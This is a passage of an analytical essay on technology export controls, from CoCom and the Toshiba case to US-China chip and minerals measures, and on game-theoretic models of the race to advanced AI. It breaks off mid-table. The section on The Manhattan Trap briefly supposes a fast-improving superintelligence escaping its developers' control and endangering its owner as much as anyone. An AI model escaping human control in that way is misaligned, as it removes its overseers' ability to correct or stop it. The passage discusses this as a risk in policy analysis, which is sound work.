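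Martin studied 99 cases of sanctions and found more cooperation when the leading country bore substantial costs itself and when an international institution supported the sanctions. The first finding is a little surprising, since costly sanctions should attract fewer allies. Martin argues that an ally fears giving up its own sales only to see the leader return to the market, and that a leader's commitment is more believable when it has already borne heavy costs. But even with institutions, Keohane and Martin expect states to cooperate only where they have significant common interests, as they accepted in a reply to the realist John Mearsheimer.

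The table assumes that every sale does the same harm. If one country can meet the adversary's whole demand, a second seller adds almost no harm, so a country that expects its ally to sell has good reason to sell too. Even a supplier worried about the harm may therefore base its decision to refuse on whether it trusts its ally to refuse as well.

### The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

Western governments faced all of these problems in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950. Most NATO members and Japan joined. They had no treaty, but they kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

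The members largely agreed about weapons but disagreed more about dual-use goods, because western Europe traded more with the East than the United States did and many European governments thought the goods less dangerous. Congress had some leverage early on through the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to cut off American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods. That threat weakened as Europe recovered. The veto also helped members coordinate, since a government that turned down a sale could stop a competitor in another member country from making it.

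Coercion could also fail. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. Consistent with Martin's point about costs, the American demand that Europeans give up their sales was less persuasive because the United States was selling the Soviet Union grain at the time.

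The most famous breach happened in the same years, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controls. The first contract was worth about $17 million, and the exporters told the Japanese authorities that the machines were a simpler model that CoCom allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985, but the machines had arrived more than a year earlier, so penalties could not undo the transfer.

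Congress later barred Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg company's trading arm from the American market for three years, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. The punishments may have deterred other companies. A payoff table with only two governments is too simple for this case because it leaves out the companies. Japan's government may well have preferred a joint refusal, but Toshiba Machine earned the money while the whole alliance bore the harm, so the company's own preferences were close to deadlock.

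It is less certain how much harm the sale did. American officials blamed it for making Soviet submarines quieter and so harder to find, but the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian police also reported that companies in several other CoCom countries had sold comparable equipment. More generally, when the Soviet Union lagged in a technology that Western governments withheld, it is hard to tell how much of the lag came from the embargo and how much from the Soviet economy.

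CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports.

### Chips since October 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. The rules covered many chips made abroad, because the factories that make them use American tools and software.

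Withholding the chips was close to a single-supplier problem, since Nvidia, an American company, designed most of them. But the equipment for making chips came from several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other essential tools. American toolmakers immediately lost sales that their foreign competitors could have taken.

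Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to impose similar controls, which took effect in July in Japan and in September in the Netherlands. In Martin's terms this was probably coercion with some coincidence of interests. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so it did not dismiss the danger. But both governments knew that the United States could have extended its own rules to foreign machines that contain American parts. The United States made its request more credible by imposing controls first and bearing the cost.

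Chinese companies used the delay to buy what they still could. China accounted for 46% of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2023. When states announce an embargo before they can enforce it, they give the rival a reason to stockpile.

### China's counter-embargo

China can also withhold technologies and materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need these materials. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls.

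The exchange sped up in 2025. In April, China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements after President Donald Trump announced new tariffs, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Rare earths are used in the strong magnets in motors and missiles. The same month, the United States stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits, but reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

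In late September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China broadened its rare earth controls in October. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, and each side suspended its latest measures for a year.

In this game, restraint means leaving exports open and racing means cutting them off. The game could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country would rather retaliate (P) than keep exporting to a rival that has cut it off (S), or chicken, in which it would rather keep exporting. In 2024 and 2025 China retaliated each time, which looks more like tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The retaliation worked at least in part, since China's controls helped make Washington back down.

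The events of November 2026 are harder to interpret. The United States tightened its chip controls again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reports that China called this a breach of the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November China extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January.

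In a game of chicken, this would count as giving way, but it could also be forgiveness with the threat kept in reserve. An economist in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* argued that renewed rare earth controls would destroy the truce and that Beijing would do better to negotiate with friendlier parts of the administration. The short extension is consistent with forgiveness because it lets China reconsider after two months instead of a year.

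Neither side has returned to open trade. China still requires licences for the minerals and bans sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that rare earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 escalation. The restrictions also work against China, because every interruption gives other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries.

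### Selling the second-best chip

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. In January 2026 a new rule replaced the government's presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports could not exceed half the number of chips Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the government charged a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell chips, though Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might get them in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

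The relative-gains formula can explain this compromise. Suppose that selling an older chip is worth 10 to the seller and 25 to the rival, while selling the newest is worth 12 to the seller and 50 to the rival. If both get nothing without a sale, a government will sell the older chip if its *k* is below 10/15, or about 0.67, and the newest only if its *k* is below 12/38, or about 0.32. A government with a *k* of 0.5 would therefore sell the older chip but not the newest.

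But Lieshout's objection applies here too, because the rival may gain something even without a sale. Suppose it responds to a refusal by building its own chips, which are worth 20 to it. The seller then earns nothing and falls behind by 20. Selling the newest chip is therefore the better choice for any *k* below 12/18, or about 0.67, as long as the rival buys chips instead of building its own.

This is essentially the case that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made for years. He wrote in remarks to Congress in December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He has also argued that sales would make China dependent on American technology. He has an obvious financial interest in the conclusion. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic,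 a competitor of Chinese AI developers, argued in January that sales would instead help China's chip industry.

Events in 2026 provided some evidence against Huang's argument. The United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a congressional committee cited in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Yet in July, Li described actual H200 deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

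Much of the obstruction came from Beijing, which restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. The first limited deliveries arrived in August. That month, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that they had come too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of these and related chips to China for the quarter ending in October, then announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping them.

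China's reluctance can be understood as a commitment problem. The United States had banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. A buyer that expects another reversal will want its own supply, even when the foreign chip is better and legally available. Permission to buy is therefore unlikely to create the dependence Huang describes unless China believes the permission will last, and no American administration can bind the next one. China might have stayed more dependent if the United States had never imposed the October 2022 controls, but the events of 2026 can't test that separate claim.

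The American side also had more than one player. As with Toshiba, the company that would earn the money, Nvidia, had different payoffs from the government that would bear the risk. A Commerce Department official pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia passed the proposed licence conditions to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, who suggested changes. Khaleej Times reports that it was unclear whether the department adopted any.

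### Does denial preserve a lead?

Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls are the best evidence that the controls limit China. The economic historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that Chinese technology companies get a fifth of their AI computing power by renting access to chips in overseas data centres, and that the share could reach a third in 2027. Companies would be unlikely to rent so much capacity in Malaysia and Japan if they could get enough good chips at home.

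The same figure also shows how incomplete the denial was. The American rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to close this gap. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Like Japan and the Netherlands before them, these countries have business to lose and less reason to fear Chinese AI. Smuggling also undermines the denial. Since 2024, American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

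Miller goes further and argues that privileged access to chips is one important reason American companies lead in AI. That is plausible, but those companies were ahead before October 2022 and had more money to spend. Their lead alone doesn't show how much the controls added to it.

The evidence that export controls helped China's chip industry has a similar weakness. China's chipmakers have taken over much of the market that Nvidia lost, and a guaranteed domestic market gives them income to invest. But Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have supported the industry anyway. The controls probably accelerated the effort by turning private companies that had preferred Nvidia into customers for Chinese chips, though nobody has a good measure of how much.

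Denial may both reduce a rival's supply and speed up its domestic production, but the reduction comes first. Suppose China makes 10 units of computing power a year and can import another 40. Its own production grows by 20% a year with imports and by 50% without them. After four years, its annual supply is about 61 units with imports and 51 without, so denial still holds it back. After five years, it is 65 with imports and 76 without. If denial raised growth only to 30%, supply without imports would take nine years to overtake supply with them.

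These growth rates are invented, but Huang and his critics disagree partly about such numbers and partly about which years matter. Someone who expects AI to become decisive within three or four years can favour denial while accepting most of what Huang says about Chinese industry. A lead of that length might also give the leading state time to pause. Someone who expects the rivalry to last decades has to care much more about the growth rate. Powell's question also matters, because a temporary lead would not justify making a competitor permanently stronger if the United States could not turn that lead into lasting power.

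## Is the race for advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Export controls slow a rival without its consent, but the United States and China could also agree to slow down together. What an agreement would need depends on whether each country would still want to race if it could trust the other to hold back. People who favour an American race usually assume that each would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human thinking, would let its owner dominate every state without it. On that view, each country should race whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma at best. Other researchers reply that a race would endanger the winner too, so each country would rather hold back if the other did, which would make the game a stag hunt.

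### First place, second place and a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents the simplest formal model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking at most or all important tasks. In the model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace (restraint) and speeding up by cutting back on safety (racing). One of the two always ends up with AGI, so restraint does not mean pausing development.

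First place is worth *A* and second place *B*. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either races, both pay a cost *c* for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers. The four payoffs are then:

- T = (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*
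- R = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
- P = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*
- S = *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*

A country that races while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the payoff from racing alone (T) is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, the game is a stag hunt.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, racing alone raises a country's chance of first place from 50% to 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, where 8 is the gap between *A* and *B*.

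| *c* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | Stag hunt |

The race becomes a stag hunt once *c* exceeds 1.6, but that alone doesn't make restraint likely. The trust threshold is 1.6/*c*, so when *c* is 2, a country needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The threshold falls to 50% only when *c* reaches 3.2.

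The model can produce only these two games as long as racing helps a country come first and *c* is positive. R exceeds P by *c*, which rules out deadlock, and P exceeds S by 1.6, which rules out chicken. No realistic choice of numbers makes governments in the model prefer a race to mutual restraint, so anyone who thinks they might has to reject the model's assumptions.

### What happens while they wait

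AGI will probably not arrive in a single step, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until it arrives. In each round without AGI, both countries earn an interim return from the AI they already have. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an average of nine rounds pass before the one in which it arrives, so small differences in these returns add up.

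If two countries each pick one course and stick to it, racing alone is worth 0.4 less than mutual restraint when *c* is 2. But if a lone racer also earns 0.1 more per round, perhaps because its products reach the market sooner, it gains an extra 0.9 over nine rounds, which makes racing alone the better choice. When *c* is 1, racing alone is worth 0.6 more than mutual restraint, but an interim return 0.1 lower per round would wipe out that gain.

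Countries do better when they can respond to each other. Suppose interim returns are the same whatever they choose, *c* is 1, and both play grim trigger. A cheater whose rival responds after one round has a 10% chance of getting T (6.6) and a 90% chance of a mutual race (5). That averages 5.16, less than the 6 it would get from restraint. Cheating has a higher expected return only if AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the rival responds. At 10% a round, the rival would have to take ten rounds to respond.

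This result makes an agreement look much more promising than in a single round, where the same numbers give a prisoner's dilemma, but it depends on an assumption that is hard to believe. In this model, a cheater loses its whole head start when the rival begins to race, and the two then have even chances again. A country that had raced in secret for nine rounds would more likely enter the open race well ahead. If it kept its 70% chance of coming first, cheating would be worth 6.6 however quickly the rival responded, and the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

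Abraham and colleagues also show that when AGI is probably far off, countries can sustain restraint as long as mutual restraint brings higher interim returns than mutual racing. But mutual racing may well bring higher returns, because faster progress gives both countries better products sooner. With *c* at 1 and nine rounds to wait, mutual racing needs to earn each country only 0.12 more per round than mutual restraint for both to prefer it. Interim returns can therefore produce the deadlock that the one-round model excludes.

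### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which removes all risk of catastrophe, or races, which brings a 15% risk if that state wins. In older models, developers instead choose how much safety to give up.

The model has four other parameters. One state may have a lead in capability, and *uncertainty* determines how far luck can overturn it. The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A catastrophe harms both states, and the harm to each can be many times larger than the prize.

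Take two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize worth 100 and uncertainty of 0.1, the lowest level that Roussel and colleagues plot. If both pause, each has an even chance of the prize, so R is 50. If one races alone, it wins 82% of the time. With a catastrophe cost of 200, T is then 82% of (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 200), or 45. Their formulas give these payoffs, rounded to whole numbers:

| Cost of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Result |
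|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 50 | 28 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 200 | 45 | 50 | 13 | −6 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.79 |
| 500 | 8 | 50 | −33 | −43 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.20 |
| 1,000 | −53 | 50 | −108 | −104 | Both pause, whatever the rival does |

The states race if the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of the prize. If the loss is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they are in a stag hunt. If it is larger, each state pauses even if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call these cases Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

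The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is clearly ahead. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice, and still wins 62% of the time if it pauses while the other races, so it can be careful. The laggard has little chance unless it races. Below about 1.4 times the prize, both race, and above about 3.6 times, both pause. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This is no longer a stag hunt, because the leader doesn't need to trust the laggard before it pauses.

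An American government that believed in a lead of this size would therefore gain little from reassurances about Chinese intentions and would instead want to know how much China feared a catastrophe.

Restraint is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. If that advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, equally capable states leave Preemption once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 0.8 times the value of the prize, and each pauses regardless of what the other does once it reaches 5.9 times. More luck in the race has a similar effect. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage.

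Several features of the model make these figures less reliable than they look. Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas someone always builds it, even when both states pause. Their moratorium is therefore a careful race, and a state that wanted nobody to have superintelligence would have different payoffs.

The 15% figure also sets both the risk from racing and the speed that racing gains. If it falls to 5%, the stag hunt runs from 2.9 to 5.2 times the prize, instead of from 1.6 to 8.9. The figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest of them, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These surveys cover AI in general, so they don't measure how much of the danger a pause would remove.

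### How much harm does a lone racer do?

The two models differ on whether a state should ever pause alone. In the RAND model, it never should. Both countries lose the full *c* as soon as either races, so if a country's rival is racing, holding back doesn't reduce the danger and only gives up the country's chance of coming first. Even when *c* is 100, its payoff is −94 if it races and −95.6 if it holds back.

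In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on who wins, and a state that pauses alone still wins 18% of the time if the two states are equally capable. Pausing alone therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%, but it also cuts the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%. The lower risk outweighs the lower chance of a safe win if the harm from a catastrophe is more than 8.9 times the value of the prize.

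The underlying question is how much of the total harm a single racer causes. In the RAND model it causes all of it, and in the other model, at equal capability, 82%. The share could be much lower. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might create more danger than one, but they don't work out what would follow. Keeping *A*, *B* and *x* as before and setting the cost of a mutual race at 4:

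| Cost when only one country races | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the RAND assumption) | 3.6 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 2 | 3.4 | Chicken |

A mutual race is equally bad in all three rows, but the rows describe different games. If one badly built system could ruin everyone, the first row is about right. If the danger comes mostly from two countries rushing to beat each other, a country racing alone could take more care, and the last row may be closer. In that case, a country could gain by visibly committing to the race and leaving its rival to give way. Warnings that "the race" is dangerous don't settle which row applies, because they usually don't distinguish the danger of one country racing from the danger of two.

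### Does a decisive prize defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing also make racing extremely dangerous. The assumptions, which they accept, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival.

One danger of racing to build superintelligence is war. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its power to retaliate would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rival didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, which is difficult for something so large, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival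 might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

Loss of control is another danger. To defeat every army and every competing AI, a system would have to improve very fast, which would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it. If it escaped control, it would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else.

Even a well-controlled superintelligence could destroy democracy in the country that built it, because the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else. This risk gives citizens a stronger reason to oppose a race than it gives their government, because a leader who expected to be one of those few might count the extra power as a benefit.

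Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their printed table swaps T and S, apparently by mistake, since restraint would then always be the better choice and trust would not matter.) The trust threshold with these payoffs is 1/9, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is even a 12% chance that its rival will. They argue that far from perfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race.

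But the threshold depends on R − T and P − S, not on the gap between R and P. If T were 9.9 instead of 2, mutual restraint would still be ten times as good as a mutual race, but the threshold would rise to 0.91. The low threshold comes from assuming that a state that wins alone ends up almost as badly off as one that loses, which supporters of a race deny.

In one of their own examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if it stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It builds because that risk is lower. This fits a stag hunt in which the United States would stop if it were sure China would too, but it would need to be more than 90% sure, and it is only 80% sure.

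Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and tyranny to the 10%. If the total risk were 30%, the threshold would fall to 0.7 and the United States would stop. Their argument depends on the size of those extra risks, which they don't estimate.

### What if winning is not decisive?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question the prize itself. A state might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and several things could keep the lead small:

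- Each advance may add only a little to military power. Armies still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.
- Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs.
- AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models.
- A state that is falling behind may resort to sabotage or military attack.

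The strongest reply is that AI could speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a rapid advance would also make loss of control more likely, and a state can't use a system it doesn't control to dominate others. That lowers the chance of a decisive win, but a state confident in its own safety work may still think its chances are good.

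In the RAND model, these doubts shrink the gap between *A* and *B*. If second place is worth 6 instead of 2, a state gains only 0.8 by racing alone, and a penalty of 1 is enough to make the game a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their whole case as a series of changes to one payoff table:

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
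| A mutual race is more dangerous than it seems | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing no longer beats restraint against a restrained rival |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt, trust threshold 0.33 |

They ask readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order, but the order is enough to tell which steps matter. Making a mutual race more dangerous lowers P but doesn't change the game. Much of their paper is about this step, including a good argument that safety research depends on being able to stop. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a state that feels it has to press on anyway. But if a lone racer would also take these risks, T should fall along with P, and the danger alone might be enough to produce a stag hunt.

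In their version, the game becomes a stag hunt only at the last step, when R rises from 3 to 5. They justify the increase partly by arguing that cooperation and deterrence can limit the risks. Someone who doubts that the two countries can cooperate effectively would leave R at 3. Restraint would then never be better than racing, and it would be equally good only for a state that was certain its rival would also show restraint.

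They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is. They add that racing makes the other side more likely to race. This effect could matter more than the payoffs. For example, if the rival is 90% likely to hold back when a state holds back, but only 10% likely when the state races, the payoffs in the first row of the table give the state an average of 2.7 for holding back and 2.2 for racing, even though those payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. But the rival can respond only if it sees the choice in time, so this is an argument about repeated dealings.

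A government can reject both papers' arguments if it believes that advanced AI offers a large prize but not world domination. Katzke and Futerman describe a danger of preventive war that depends on a decisive advantage, and the danger shrinks if the advantage is merely large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as the pursuit of AI powerful enough for domination, so their argument doesn't cover a state that only wants a richer economy and a better army. Such a state might still cut corners to develop the technology first.

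### A modest risk and a large prize

A government deciding whether to race alone would weigh the harm of a catastrophe against what success would gain it over mutual restraint. If we ignore the chance of losing the race, then at a 15% risk of catastrophe, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint once the catastrophe is about 6 times as bad as success is good. At a 2% risk, the catastrophe has to be 49 times as bad, and at 0.5%, 199 times. Someone who is thinking of human extinction may consider it more than 199 times as bad, but someone who is thinking of a serious accident that the country would survive will probably put it below 49. Officials can therefore take AI risk seriously and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

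Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British AI safety summit the following month, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of this evidence predates January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on his first day. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

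Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the White House's July 2025 AI plan, which called it "imperative" that America and its allies "win this race". In 2024, a congressional commission on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. By 2025, official American statements gave much more weight to winning than to the risk. But in an October 2025 poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

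The evidence on China is different but no easier to interpret. In a 2025 study cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence about its spending supports the claim that it is racing to AGI. Abraham and colleagues mention signs that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities.

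A state can easily talk about risk without meaning it, especially if it is behind and would like the leader to slow down. A shortage of advanced chips could also make a country look restrained when it would race if it could. All these statements and findings date from 2025 or earlier, and a government's view of AI can change quickly.

If they reflect what the two governments believe, America and China may not be playing the same game. For example, America might value first place at *A* = 10 and second place at *B* = 2, with a cost of *c* = 1, which is a prisoner's dilemma. China might see the same first prize and cost, but think that a country which adopts AI well can get *B* = 6 from second place.

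| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| China | 7.8 | 8 | 7 | 6.2 |

China would hold back if the United States did. But the United States races whatever China does, so China does better by racing too, and each ends up with a payoff 1 lower than under mutual restraint. Even a sincere Chinese promise to hold back would not change this. The United States would hold back only if it saw the prize as smaller or the risk as greater, or if an agreement penalized cheating.

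But American officials might rank mutual restraint first and doubt that China would keep to it. They would then talk about winning in much the same way, and Chinese promises that the United States could check might be enough to persuade them to hold back.

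## How much safety do racing developers give up?

A state that decides to race must also decide how many safety tests, if any, to skip, and its choice may depend on how close its rival is. Payoff tables leave out this choice because they represent racing as a single option with a fixed danger.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work on this question extends. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's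 success as bad as a disaster.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

In a race where the leader has a capability of 0.7, the laggard has 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the leader wins if both choose full safety. The leader then gets a payoff of 1 and the laggard gets 0.5. But the laggard could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety until the laggard would no longer gain by overtaking it.

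Call the leader's advantage *d* (here 0.2) and its safety *s*. A laggard that lets the leader win expects (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, it has to cut its safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its expected payoff. It stays behind as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The race therefore has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. The laggard's safety level is 0.2, which makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it were any safer.

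Both teams would have done better with full safety. The laggard's payoff is 0.5 if both teams are careful (R), 0.2 if neither is (P), and 0.8 if only the leader is (T), so it is tempted to cut corners when the leader is careful. The leader wins anyway if both are careful, so it cuts corners only for fear that the laggard will. An agreement between these two would therefore mainly have to restrain the laggard.

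A larger lead makes the race safer, and more enmity makes it more dangerous. Increasing the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8, while keeping the original lead but increasing enmity to 1 lowers it to 0.2. If the teams are equally capable, neither takes any care and disaster is certain. That result is hard to believe, and it follows from the assumption that even the smallest advantage in score decides the race.

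### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability usually matters more than cutting corners, which can add at most 1 to a team's score. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| *µ* | Enmity | Neither knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
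|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The effect is clearest in the last two columns of the third row. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too, which is rare. When each team knows both capabilities, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close in capability, which is much more common.

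The bottom row is an exception, as Armstrong and colleagues noticed. When enmity is moderate and capability matters little, the race is safer if the teams know about each other. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in their model, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. But a state can hardly choose not to know how good its own laboratories are, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

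### What luck does to the result

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but lets the team with the lower score sometimes win. This happens less often when the race's *decisiveness*, *m*, is higher. If one team scores 0.1 higher than the other, it wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 73% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described, in which the team with the higher score always wins.

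Luck changes the prediction for equal rivals. Each has an even chance of winning, so a small reduction in a team's safety lowers its expected payoff by half that amount. The reduction also raises its chance of winning by *m*/4 times the same amount, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. The gain and loss balance when *mes*/4 = 1/2, so each team's safety is 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 when *m* is 10 and 0.8 when *m* is 5.

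Solving the model for unequal rivals who know each other's capabilities, with the same enmity, gives these chances of disaster:

| Leader's advantage | Better score always wins | *m* = 10 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
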